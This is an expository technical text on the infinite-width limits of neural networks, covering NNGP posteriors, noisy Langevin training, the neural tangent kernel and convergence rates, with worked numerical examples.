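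The Gaussian likelihood exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/2σ²) satisfies the conditions if σ² is the same at every width, because it never exceeds 1 and its form doesn't change as the network widens. For noisy training, this means holding the temperature T fixed as N grows. Bauer and colleagues lower the temperature as 1/N, which breaks this condition and is one way to explain why their hidden layers can keep adapting. The theorem also doesn't cover T = 0, where the likelihood becomes an infinitely sharp spike at a perfect fit.

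Convergence of the posterior mean needs one more condition, because the output f(x₀) is continuous but not bounded. A variable that equals N with probability 1/N, and 0 otherwise, converges to 0 as N grows, although its mean is always 1. Hron and colleagues rule this out by requiring the prior average of |f(x₀)| to converge to its value under the limit. For one hidden layer, the prior variance of f(x₀) is K¹(x₀, x₀) at every width, so draws with |f(x₀)| above some level M contribute at most K¹(x₀, x₀)/M to the average. This bound shrinks to 0 as M grows, equally at every width, so the condition holds. For deeper networks they rely on existing results about averages under the prior.

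With a Gaussian process prior and a Gaussian likelihood, the posterior mean converges, as width grows, to the regression formula k₀ · (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y with the NNGP kernel. The theorem holds for a fixed data set and concerns the exact posterior, regardless of how one samples from it.

### The function learns, but no single weight does

Hron and colleagues also studied the weights, measuring each one in units of its prior standard deviation so that the 1/N scaling doesn't hide any change. In the infinite-width limit, any fixed finite set of weights has the same distribution after seeing the data as before. The only exception is a bias on the output.

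A linear model with N weights shows how a function can learn while each weight barely changes. Let the output at the training input be the sum of all the weights, each with prior mean 0 and variance 1/N, so that the output has prior variance 1. Let the target be 1 and the noise variance 0.25. The posterior output then has mean 0.8 and variance 0.2, but the mean of each weight has moved only from 0 to 0.8/N. At N = 10,000 this is a shift of 0.00008, compared with a prior standard deviation of 0.01. Each pair of weights has also become slightly anticorrelated, with a correlation of about −0.00008. There are so many pairs that these correlations account for nearly all of the fall in the output's variance from 1 to 0.2.

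The joint distribution of the weights has therefore not returned to the prior. In this example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior over all the weights, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, is about 0.72 whatever the width. Hron and colleagues likewise find that this divergence does not vanish for Bayesian linear regression as the number of weights grows. They also caution that one can infer little about any particular finite network from their limit for the weights.

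Some popular approximations lose this information. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for odd activation functions such as tanh, the best such approximation converges to the prior as the width grows, so in the limit its predictions do not depend on the data.

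With one hidden layer, the output in rescaled units is (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼφ(hⱼ). If aⱼ and hⱼ are independent, its mean is (1/√N) Σⱼ E[aⱼ]E[φ(hⱼ)], and for an odd activation both averages are zero unless the approximation shifts the weights away from their prior means. Each shift adds to the KL divergence from the prior, and for the best approximation the total stays below a bound that doesn't depend on the width. The sum therefore stays bounded, and the factor 1/√N sends the mean to zero. The exact posterior can keep a nonzero mean because it correlates aⱼ slightly with φ(hⱼ) in every unit.

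In a test with two observations, at −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found that above a width of about 1,000 the approximate posterior mean stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean. The result does not hold for ReLU, which is not odd, although they give an example in which ReLU networks also underfit. The problem does not affect noisy gradient descent, which makes no independence assumption.

### A test with exact samples

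Hron and colleagues checked the posterior theorem by rejection sampling. They repeatedly drew all the weights from the prior, computed the likelihood exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/2σ²), which lies between 0 and 1, and kept each draw with that probability. The accepted draws are exact, independent samples from the posterior. With long simulations, the usual way to sample a Bayesian network's posterior, one can't be sure the whole posterior has been explored, and rejection sampling avoids this problem.

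Their networks had three hidden layers of units with the activation function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve much like tanh, and the observation noise was σ² = 0.01. For each width they made two million proposals:

| Width | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 |
| 10 | 6,796 |
| 100 | 8,348 |
| 1,000 | 8,596 |

They then compared the mean and covariance of the accepted networks with the Gaussian process formulas at 100 evenly spaced inputs between −π and π. Both moved towards the NNGP values as the width grew. In the plots, the predictions of the wide networks became indistinguishable from those of the NNGP but stayed clearly different from those of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes wide networks trained without noise.

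The fraction of accepted proposals estimates the prior average of the likelihood, which is the denominator in the proof and must converge to a positive value for the proof to work. This fraction rises from 0.16% to 0.43% and is nearly flat over the last factor of ten in width.

The test is convincing but small. Each additional training point lowers the chance that a random network fits all the data, so rejection sampling is impractical for more than a handful of points. Larger tests have to rely on simulations such as Langevin dynamics, which introduce their own errors.

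### When the limit is not a Gaussian process

The theorem of Hron and colleagues still holds for the softmax likelihood, the usual choice for classification, because that likelihood is bounded and continuous. The prior still converges to a Gaussian process, but the posterior does not, because multiplying a Gaussian by a softmax likelihood gives a non-Gaussian distribution. The regression formula therefore no longer applies, and computing the average prediction requires numerical approximation.

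The Gaussian limit can also fail for the prior itself, because the central limit theorem needs terms with finite variance and a heavy-tailed prior on the output weights can violate this. The output then converges to an α-stable process, of which the Gaussian process is the case α = 2. Neal had already noticed that such priors let a few hidden units make large contributions, whereas each unit's contribution is negligible in the Gaussian limit. He knew of no simple way to describe the distributions over functions that these priors produce.

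*Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) made inference possible for one hidden layer by writing the α-stable process as a Gaussian process with a random kernel. The method samples the kernel and applies the usual Gaussian process formulas to each sample. It predicted functions with jumps better than ordinary Gaussian processes and finite Bayesian networks, but the computation grows quickly with the number of input features, so it suits problems with two or three. Ordinary weight decay always gives a Gaussian prior, so noisy training produces the α-stable limit only with a different penalty. For example, a Cauchy prior (α = 1) of scale s corresponds to a penalty of T log(1 + w²/s²) on each weight.

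A narrow layer also changes the limit. Suppose one hidden layer, called a bottleneck, keeps a fixed number of units while the others grow, as in an autoencoder, which compresses its input and reconstructs it. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) prove in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* that the network converges to a composition of Gaussian processes. The part below the bottleneck gives a random function from one Gaussian process, and the part above it is another Gaussian process that takes that function's values as inputs. The bottleneck raised the likelihood of the data under the model on three example data sets. It also makes the network's outputs depend on one another, whereas in the ordinary limit they are independent even though they share every hidden unit.

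Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list that independence as a drawback of Gaussian priors, along with hidden layers that do not represent features of the data. They also note that the weights of trained networks are dependent and heavy-tailed. In the prior they study, all the weights leaving a hidden unit share one random variance, so some units matter more than others. As the width grows, the output under this prior converges to a mixture of Gaussian processes. If the likelihood is Gaussian and the random covariance matrix is invertible, they find that the limiting posterior is also a Gaussian mixture, with outputs that depend on one another.

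In all three cases the kernel stays random at infinite width, so the data can change which kernels are probable. In the ordinary limit the kernel is a fixed function that the data cannot change.

### How fast the limit arrives

A limit theorem doesn't give the width a network needs for the Gaussian process to be a good approximation. Work from 2025 and 2026, mostly on the prior, gives rates at which the network's outputs at a fixed set of inputs approach the Gaussian process as width grows.

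*Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) gives the sharpest result, for fully connected networks of fixed depth with Gaussian weights. The gap between the network's output distribution and its Gaussian limit shrinks as 1/N, where N is the width, and no faster rate is possible in general. This rate holds in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. It also holds in a Wasserstein distance, which pairs up draws from the two distributions as closely as possible and measures how far apart the pairs are. Both results require the limiting covariance matrix to be invertible.

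The rate is 1/N even though the random covariance A differs from its limit by about 1/√N, because the deviations go both ways. Mixing Gaussians that are slightly too wide with others that are slightly too narrow cancels most of the error, and the remainder is on the order of the squared deviation, as in the excess kurtosis of 15/N above. Celli and Peccati also prove a version for the posterior, which adds a convergence rate to the theorem of Hron and colleagues for any bounded continuous likelihood.

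The prior can converge to a Gaussian process even when the weights are not Gaussian. In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) proves a convergence rate of 1/√N, where N is the width, for independent weights with enough finite moments, Gaussian biases and an activation function of bounded slope. For several inputs, the result needs further conditions. She also lets the depth grow with the width, but only in proportion to (log₂ N)^(1/3), which increases from about 2.2 to 2.7 as the width goes from a thousand to a million. Celli notes that this restriction is not sharp. With Gaussian weights, ReLU units, a single input and suitable variances, the gap between the network's prior and its Gaussian limit is at most of order depth divided by width.

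*Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves convergence to a Gaussian process at a rate of 1/√N in Wasserstein distance for networks that reuse their weights. These include recurrent networks and, with an extension of the tensor program language, networks with attention layers. The proof also requires activation functions with bounded slope.

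All of these bounds contain constants that depend on the inputs. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) examined how such a constant grows with the number of inputs n. For one hidden layer with a polynomial activation function, they bound the total error over n evenly spread inputs by a constant times √(n/N), which is informative only if the width N grows faster than n. The error per input does not grow with n, and from this they derive a rate of 1/√N for the largest gap anywhere on a bounded region of inputs. There is no comparable result for activation functions such as tanh or ReLU, because the proof needs a kernel matrix whose rank stays bounded as inputs are added. The 1/N bounds cover these functions but don't specify how the error depends on the inputs, so we can't use them to work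 out how wide a network must be for 10,000 training points rather than 100.

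## What exactly equals what, and under which conditions?

Noisy training assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, while Gaussian process regression involves only functions. Adding up the probabilities of all weight settings that produce the same outputs connects the two.

### From weights to functions

In the long run, noisy training samples weights w with probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/T) · exp(−γ‖w‖²/2T). Many settings of w give the same function. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, relabelling the units alone gives 1000! equivalent settings, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Ben-David and Ringel note that the distribution over weights therefore probably has many separate peaks, and that considering the distribution over functions instead largely removes them.

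Take the n training inputs and one new input x₀, and write f₀, f₁, …, fₙ for the network's outputs there. Gather all the weight settings that produce one particular list of outputs. The loss depends on the weights only through f₁ to fₙ, so it has the same value for the whole group, and the factor exp(−L/T) comes out in front. What remains is the total prior probability of the group. The density of the outputs is therefore

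p(f₀, …, fₙ | data) ∝ exp(−Σᵢ(fᵢ − yᵢ)²/2T) · P₀(f₀, …, fₙ),

where P₀ is the density of the outputs of a network whose weights are random Gaussian numbers of variance T/γ. Naveh and colleagues write this for the whole function at once, which requires a limiting procedure to define an integral over functions. Ringel and colleagues use the finite list, which is enough because a prediction at x₀ involves no other inputs. They stress that the step is exact, so it holds for a network of any width.

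The first factor, the likelihood, is the same for every network. Naveh and colleagues point out that everything that distinguishes one network from another, such as its depth, activation function or weight decay, enters through the prior P₀. Cohen and colleagues describe P₀ as the distribution of the network's outputs after training on no data, so one could measure it by removing the loss and training with only weight decay and noise. Naveh and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Its outputs had a variance of about 25 without data, while with data each output fluctuated by only about 0.1 around its average over time.

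Infinite width enters only in the last step. As N → ∞, P₀ becomes a Gaussian density with mean zero, whose covariances are the values of the NNGP kernel. To find the posterior, treat each target as an output plus independent noise of variance T. The targets then have covariance matrix K + TI, and their covariances with f₀ form the list k₀. Now consider the remainder

r = f₀ − k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹ y.

The residual r = f₀ − k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹ y has covariance k₀ − k₀(K + TI)⁻¹(K + TI) = 0 with the targets y. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so r has the same distribution whatever the targets are. Its mean is zero and its variance is k(x₀, x₀) − k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹ k₀. Given the targets, f₀ is therefore Gaussian with this variance and with mean k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹ y, as in Gaussian process regression.

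### The equality

Let w_t be the weights of a network of width N at time t under the Langevin equation. Then

lim_{N→∞} lim_{τ→∞} (1/τ) ∫₀^τ f(x₀; w_t) dt = k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹ y.

The left side is an average over one endless run.

The result first takes the run length to infinity at a fixed width, then takes the width to infinity. It therefore doesn't cover runs of fixed length in increasingly wide networks. The data set and the input dimension also stay fixed, as *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* states for the exact posterior.

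Averaging over many separate runs at one late moment gives the same result if every run has reached equilibrium. Ben-David and Ringel suggest averaging over both time and starting points when a network is too narrow for its runs to move freely between valleys. This covers more of the posterior than a single run, but the average is only approximate. If runs stay in the valleys where they began, each valley is weighted by how often a random start leads into it, which need not match its posterior probability.

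The variance of the output f(x₀) over time tends to the posterior variance V(x₀). For this, the extra condition that Hron and colleagues need for the mean must also hold for f(x₀)², and it again does for a network with one hidden layer.

### A prediction by hand

Take a network with one hidden layer of N = 1,000 ReLU units and no biases,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, vⱼ · x).

The inputs are points on the unit circle. The two training examples are at 0° with target 1 and at 90° with target −1. We want the average output at 30° after noisy training at T = 0.1, with weight decay 0.1 on the hidden weights vⱼ and 50 on the readout weights aⱼ.

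The training settings determine the Bayesian assumptions. The noise variance is σ² = T = 0.1. Each prior variance is T/γ, which is 0.1/0.1 = 1 for a hidden weight and 0.1/50 = 0.002 = 2/N for a readout weight.

*Kernel.* On the unit circle vⱼ · x has variance 1, so with a readout variance of 2/N the ReLU kernel for two inputs an angle θ apart is

k(θ) = (1/π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

| Angle | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
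|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 0.881 | 0.609 | 0.318 |

*Weights on the targets.* The test input lies 30° from the first example and 60° from the second, so k₀ = (0.881, 0.609). The list c = (K + TI)⁻¹k₀ solves

1.1c₁ + 0.318c₂ = 0.881

0.318c₁ + 1.1c₂ = 0.609,

which gives c₁ = 0.699 and c₂ = 0.351.

*Mean.* The prediction is 0.699 × 1 + 0.351 × (−1) = 0.348.

*Variance.* It is 1 − (0.881 × 0.699 + 0.609 × 0.351) = 1 − 0.830 = 0.170.

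The same formula gives 0.872 and −0.872 at the two training inputs. The average network misses its targets by 0.128 because part of each target may be noise. These numbers are exact for an infinitely wide network, and at a width of 1,000 they change by an amount of order 1/N.

### One network and the average

A variance of 0.170 means a standard deviation of 0.41, which is larger than the predicted mean. If you stopped training at an arbitrary late moment, the output at 30° would be negative about one time in five.

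The scatter adds to a single network's error. Naveh and colleagues show that its expected squared error is the squared error of the average plus the posterior variance. Suppose the true function in the example is cos 2θ, which equals 1 at 0°, −1 at 90° and 0.5 at 30°. The average misses by 0.152, so its squared error is 0.023. A single network's expected squared error is 0.023 + 0.170 = 0.193, about eight times as much. Helias and colleagues point out that the spread of outputs across several trained networks, or across several late moments of one run, gives a practical estimate of how uncertain the prediction is.

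The average of 100 independent snapshots estimates the mean with a standard error of 0.04, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 1,700 snapshots. Successive steps of a run are not independent, and if the outputs stay correlated for about s steps, averaging over t steps in each of m runs leaves a variance of roughly V(x₀) · s/(t·m). Naveh and colleagues use this relation to check their runs. With s = 1,000, an error of 0.01 takes 1.7 million steps after equilibrium in a single run, or 17,000 in each of 100 runs.

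This affects any experiment that compares a network with the formula. Even if the equality held exactly, an average over 100 independent snapshots would differ from 0.348, with a mean squared difference of 0.0017. Naveh and colleagues report that this scatter was the main source of statistical error in all their convolutional experiments.

### The conditions

| Condition | What it provides | In the example |
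|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | A Gaussian likelihood, and so a formula for the average | σ² = 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise, equally strong in every weight and uncorrelated | A long-run distribution that is the Bayesian posterior | √(0.2η) ξ at each step |
| Weight decay that grows with width | A proper prior, with outputs of the same typical size at every width | 0.1 for hidden weights, 50 for readout weights |
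| Small steps | Agreement between the discrete steps and the Langevin equation | η well below 0.0028 |
| Equilibrium | An average that does not depend on the initial weights | A run much longer than the outputs stay correlated |
| N much larger than n | A Gaussian prior with a fixed kernel | 1,000 units, 2 examples |
| Averaging | The posterior mean instead of a single draw | About 1,700 independent snapshots for an error of 0.01 |

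The squared loss and the large width matter only for the formula. If the noise is unequal, the dynamics have not reached equilibrium, or the steps are not small, the samples come from a different distribution.

Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature of the energy. For the readout weights, weight decay contributes 50 to this curvature and the loss contributes about 659, which is N/2 times the largest eigenvalue of K, 1.318. The limit is therefore about 2/709 = 0.0028. Both contributions are proportional to N, so doubling the width halves the largest stable step.

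The equality concerns only the outputs, so it does not require the whole network to reach equilibrium. Naveh and colleagues, like Cohen and colleagues, argue that the average output must settle but the weights need not. How long the average output takes to settle is a separate question.

N must be large compared with n, not just large. Helias and colleagues write the joint density of the outputs and their covariance matrix A, which varies with the hidden weights, as a single exponential. Its exponent has a part proportional to N, which penalises any A that differs from the kernel K, and parts of order n, which come from the outputs. When N is much larger than n, the penalty dominates and A stays at K. If n grows in proportion to N, the penalty and the output terms are comparable, and the data can change the kernel.

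### Does the weight decay hold the network back?

A readout decay of 50 looks severe, and at a width of one million it would be 50,000. Ringel and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own argument, since an enormous number of weights may do no harm only because the decay is strong enough to cancel the extra freedom.

Without noise the worry would be well founded. In the example, the weight-decay penalty on one hidden unit is ½(0.1‖v‖² + 50a²), which is at least about 2.24|a|‖v‖. The loss is 1 when the network outputs zero everywhere, and it can fall by no more than the increase in f₁ − f₂, the difference between the outputs at the two training inputs. One unit can raise this difference by at most |a|‖v‖. Every unit with nonzero weights therefore adds more to the penalty than it can remove from the loss, so the energy is lowest when all the weights are zero. A network at the peak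 of the posterior over weights would output 0 at every input, whereas the posterior mean at the training inputs is ±0.872.

The noise matters because it keeps the weights at their prior size, about 1 for the hidden weights and 0.045 for the readout weights. Ringel and colleagues use this to answer the objection. Each readout weight is only of size 1/√N, but N of them together can produce an output of order √N. In the example, setting all 1,000 readout weights to +0.045 gives an output of about 18 at every input, while random signs typically give an output of size 1.

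Fitting the data takes far less than that. Shifting each readout weight in proportion to its hidden unit's output at one input can raise the network's output there by 1. The shifts average about 0.0016 for the active units, under 4% of the weights' prior standard deviation, and add 0.05 to the decay energy. At a width of one million, the decay is 1,000 times as strong, but the sum of the squared shifts is 1,000 times smaller, so the added energy is still 0.05.

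The decay thus leaves functions within reach and charges for them, at a rate that doesn't depend on the width. In the infinite-width limit, as Naveh and colleagues recall from the theory of Gaussian processes, the posterior mean is the function that minimises

(1/2T) Σᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ½‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is a norm that the kernel defines. In the example, the cheapest function that passes exactly through the targets 1 and −1 has a penalty of 1.47. If both targets were 1, the penalty would be only 0.76, because the kernel gives the two outputs a positive correlation. The posterior mean accepts a small misfit and brings the total for the actual targets down to 1.28. There is a real restriction here, but it lies in which functions the kernel makes expensive. If these are the functions that the task requires, the network needs more data or a lower temperature.

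The preference for functions with a small norm would remain even without weight decay. Ringel and colleagues note that if each weight has a uniform prior over an interval, with the same variance as before, the wide limit has the same kernel. This requires inputs with many features, so that the inputs to the hidden units are still close to Gaussian. Inside the interval there is no decay, so the prior density of a set of outputs is the volume of weight settings that produce them, and this volume is larger for functions with a small norm.

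Ringel and colleagues also answer the objection without relying on weight decay. Training very wide networks by plain gradient descent, with no decay or noise, gives a regression formula of the same form but with a different kernel.

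## Does training without noise give the same answer?

Training without noise generally gives a different answer. The regression formula for plain gradient descent has a different kernel from the one for noisy training, and the distribution of predictions across many very wide networks trained without noise is not the posterior of any fixed prior. Without noise, the trained network still depends on its random starting weights. Even weak noise eventually removes that dependence, and the average prediction slowly drifts from the gradient descent formula to the noisy training formula.

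### Linearising around the starting weights

Suppose training starts from random weights w₀ and follows gradient flow, with no noise and no weight decay. In a very wide network, as under the posterior, each weight moves only slightly to fit the data. Over such short distances the output is close to its first-order expansion,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

This is linear in the weights, though not in the input x. Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that if the step size is below a threshold, the training path of a wide network stays within order 1/√N of the path of its linear approximation. They also trained networks with three hidden layers of ReLU units on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights shrank as 1/√N in the first and last layers and as 1/N in the middle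 layers.

Gradient flow moves the weights along −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). Taking the product with ∇f(x) gives the change in the output at any input x:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. In a finite network, it depends on the current weights. As the width goes to infinity, it becomes a fixed function that can be computed with a layer-by-layer recursion, much like the NNGP kernel.

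The ReLU network from the worked prediction shows the difference between the two kernels. Its training inputs sit at 0° and 90° on the unit circle, with targets 1 and −1, and the test input is at 30°. Write the network as

f(x) = √(2/N) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, vⱼ · x),

with every weight starting as a standard Gaussian number, which leaves the NNGP kernel k(θ) unchanged. The gradients with respect to the readout weights aⱼ contribute exactly k(θ) to the NTK, and those with respect to the hidden weights vⱼ add a second term:

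Θ(θ) = k(θ) + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

| Angle | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP kernel k | 1 | 0.881 | 0.609 | 0.318 |
| NTK Θ | 2 | 1.603 | 0.942 | 0.318 |

With a constant kernel the training equation has an exact solution. Let g(x) be the output at the starting weights, g_train the list of its values at the training inputs, Θ the matrix of NTK values between training inputs, and Θ₀ the list of NTK values between x and the training inputs. Then

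f_t(x) = g(x) + Θ₀ · Θ⁻¹(I − e^{−Θt})(y − g_train).

After long training the exponential vanishes, and the final function is the random starting function g plus a kernel regression on g's training errors. Since g averages to zero over random starts, the average prediction is Θ₀ · Θ⁻¹y, the same as the mean prediction of Gaussian process regression with the NTK as the kernel and no observation noise. In the example, the average prediction grows toward 0.393 in proportion to 1 − e^{−1.68t}, while the NNGP formula without observation noise gives 0.399. The gap is tiny here, but it can be large on real data.

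The NTK also depends on the layers' relative step sizes. If the same network has undivided outputs and one step size for all weights, as in the previous section, then at width N = 1,000 the readout part of the kernel is N/2 = 500 times larger and the hidden part is unchanged. The kernel is then nearly proportional to k, and training acts almost entirely on the readout weights.

A fixed kernel makes the theory exact but prevents it from describing feature learning. For this reason, the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls the NTK framework elegant but conceptually limited. The NNGP limit cannot describe feature learning either.

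### A Gaussian ensemble with no prior behind it

Now train many networks from independent random starts. The final output f(x) is a constant plus a linear combination of starting outputs, and in a very wide network the starting outputs are jointly Gaussian. So the ensemble is Gaussian too. Writing c = Θ⁻¹Θ₀, its variance at x is

k(x, x) − 2c · k₀ + c · Kc.

This mixes the two kernels. The random start comes from the NNGP, with kernel K, while training corrects it according to the NTK. In the example, c = (0.745, 0.353) and the variance is 0.105.

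No plausible Gaussian process prior gives this ensemble as its posterior. Conditioning the NNGP, which is the distribution of the untrained networks, on the data gives a mean of 0.399, but the ensemble's mean is 0.393. The only other Gaussian process priors worth trying are those that give the right mean for every data set, and their kernels must be multiples of Θ. With Θ itself as the prior kernel, the posterior variance is 0.474 at 30° and 1.948 at 180°. The ensemble's variances are 0.105 and 0.921, which are 22% and 47% of those values, so no single multiple of Θ fits both.

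For a fixed set of training inputs, one can construct a prior after the fact that reproduces the ensemble. But adding an example would change that prior, so it can't represent beliefs held before seeing the data. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent draws functions from a Gaussian process, but that these draws are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They mention one exception, when the two kernels are proportional, as in a network with an identity activation function and no biases.

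### Two repairs

The simpler repair is to train only the last layer. If the hidden weights stay at their random starting values, only the readout weights contribute to the tangent kernel, and in the wide limit it is the NNGP kernel, up to a constant that doesn't affect the final prediction. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, states the general rule that the two kernels coincide when only the last layer trains and usually differ otherwise. The trained function is then

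g(x) + k₀ · K⁻¹(y − g_train).

The part g(x) − k₀ · K⁻¹g_train is independent of g_train, by the covariance argument that gave the regression formula in the previous section, and its variance equals the posterior variance. Adding k₀ · K⁻¹y shifts its mean to the posterior mean. Each trained network is therefore one exact draw from the NNGP posterior with noiseless targets. In the example, the draws have mean 0.399 and variance 0.104. Matthews and colleagues call the procedure "sample-then-optimise". Its drawback is that the hidden layers remain random and learn nothing.

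He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, train every layer and correct the starting function instead. Training adjusts all the weights, so the Bayesian model that matches the linear approximation has a prior in which all the weights are random, and functions drawn from that prior have covariance Θ. The network's starting function has only covariance K, so it lacks the variance due to the hidden weights, Θ − K.

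They put it back by adding a random function δ(x) to each network and keeping δ fixed during training. To build δ, they draw a second, independent set of starting weights, set its readout weights to zero, and take its dot product with the gradient ∇f(x; w₀). In the wide limit, δ is a Gaussian process with kernel Θ − K, independent of the network's starting output, so the network plus δ starts as a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel Θ. The output's gradients are unchanged because δ doesn't depend on the trainable weights. After training, each network is a draw from the posterior with the NTK as its prior kernel. The extra computation is negligible.

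The average prediction stays the same, 0.393 in the example, because δ averages to zero, and only the spread changes. He and colleagues prove that the repaired ensemble's variance is at least as large as the ordinary ensemble's, which is at least as large as the NNGP posterior's. In the example, the three variances are 0.474, 0.105 and 0.104. To model noisy targets, the method trains each network on its own randomly perturbed copy of the targets, with a penalty that pulls its weights back towards their starting values.

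The repaired ensemble is Bayesian, but it still doesn't give the answer of noisy training, which has the NNGP kernel in its prior.

### Adding a little noise back

In *Connecting NTK and NNGP*, Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024) connect the two answers by following a wide network through noisy training, from its random start to equilibrium. Their fully connected networks divide each layer's output by √N, so the prior variance of a weight is the same at every width. Training follows the Langevin equation with weight decay γ = T/σ_w², and the variance of the starting weights, σ₀², need not equal the prior variance σ_w².

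To see what the noise and the weight decay do by themselves, remove the data. Each weight then follows

dw = −γw dt + √(2T) dB.

Its mean stays at zero, and its covariance between times t and t′ is

m(t, t′) = σ_w² e^{−γ|t − t′|} + (σ₀² − σ_w²) e^{−γ(t + t′)}.

The first term describes how a weight that has settled into its prior distribution loses correlation with its earlier values. The second is the remaining effect of an initial distribution that differs from the prior. Both decay with the time constant 1/γ = σ_w²/T, so at a fixed prior variance, halving the temperature doubles the time the weights take to lose their initial values. In the earlier two-weight example, the second weight, which the training data didn't constrain, follows this formula exactly.

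At low temperature, the gradient of the loss starts at order 1 while the decay and the noise are of order T, so for a time of order 1 the loss falls almost as if there were no noise. Once the loss has fallen to order T, the remaining gradient is no stronger than the decay and the noise. The weights then wander among the many settings that fit the data, over times of order σ_w²/T, until they reach equilibrium. In the ReLU example with σ_w² = 1, T = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the average error decays with a time constant of 0.6 (60 steps), and the wandering has a time constant of 1,000 (100,000 steps).

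### One kernel for both phases

The mean prediction at any time depends on all the errors made so far. In the limit of infinite width, Avidan and colleagues find

⟨f(x; t)⟩ = Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ D(t, t′; x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − ⟨f(xᵢ; t′)⟩) dt′,

where the angle brackets average over starts and noise. The function D, which they call the neural dynamical kernel, is

D(t, t′; x, x′) = e^{−γ|t − t′|} ⟨∇f(x; t) · ∇f(x′; t′)⟩₀,

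and the subscript 0 means that the weights move under decay and noise alone, with the covariance m(t, t′).

An error at time t′ pushes the weights along the gradient at that time. By time t, weight decay has shrunk the push by the factor e^{−γ(t − t′)}. The push's effect on the output also depends on the gradient at time t, which differs from the gradient at t′ because the weights have drifted. D combines the decay and the change in gradient. When t = t′, D is the NTK of a network whose weights have variance m(t, t), and at the start of training it is the ordinary NTK.

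During the fast phase there is almost no decay or drift, so D stays at its starting value Θ. Differentiating the integral equation then gives the NTK training equation. Ringel and colleagues also recover the NTK dynamics from a theory of noisy training.

The long-time result follows from a relation between D and the fluctuations of an untrained network. Let C(τ; x, x′) be the covariance between the output at x and the output at x′ a time τ earlier, when only decay and noise act and the weights have settled into the prior. For a network of any depth,

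D = −(1/T) dC/dτ.

At τ = 0, C is the NNGP kernel, and its initial rate of decrease, divided by T, is the NTK. As the random network slowly drifts, the NNGP kernel therefore measures the size of its fluctuations and the NTK measures their speed. At a single input of the ReLU example, C starts at 1 and initially falls at the rate 2T, which gives the diagonal entries 1 and 2 in the table.

Integrating D over the whole past gives C(0)/T, or K/T. When the average output on the training inputs has stopped changing, the integral equation becomes f = (1/T)K(y − f), so f = K(K + TI)⁻¹y. The same step for a test input gives k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹y, the NNGP regression formula. Avidan and colleagues describe the underlying identity as a form of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem of statistical mechanics, which relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response when pushed. The result holds at any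 temperature.

It also fills a gap in the previous section's equality, which takes the running time to infinity before the width. Here the width goes to infinity first, at fixed time, and the end point is the same. The derivation uses physicists' path-integral methods and keeps the number of training examples fixed.

### The slow phase can help or hurt

Avidan and colleagues used Langevin dynamics to train a network with one hidden layer of erf units to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The test loss fell fast at first and then fluctuated widely for a long time before its statistics settled. The training loss stayed low throughout, and the spread of the weights grew gradually from σ₀ to σ_w.

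They computed the average prediction by solving the integral equations numerically for infinitely wide networks on the same kind of task, starting from the end of the fast phase. With erf units, the result depended on the starting variance, which shapes the NTK, and the prior variance, which shapes the NNGP kernel. Small weights keep erf units in their nearly linear range, which hurts accuracy. With a small σ₀ and a large σ_w, accuracy was 10% better at equilibrium than after the fast phase. With the sizes reversed, it was 12% better after the fast phase, so continuing the noisy run until it reached the Bayesian answer would have made the classifier worse.

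With ReLU units, changing the variance of the weights only multiplies the kernels by a constant. The variances therefore don't affect either end point, but they do affect the path between them. The test error moved steadily from one end point to the other when σ₀ was large and σ_w small, but not when σ₀ was small and σ_w large. So a noisy run may not have reached equilibrium even if its test error has risen or levelled off for a while.

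These curves are calculated from the theory, not measured on trained networks, and they describe the average prediction of a large ensemble. The simulated network confirms the two phases but not the accuracy differences.

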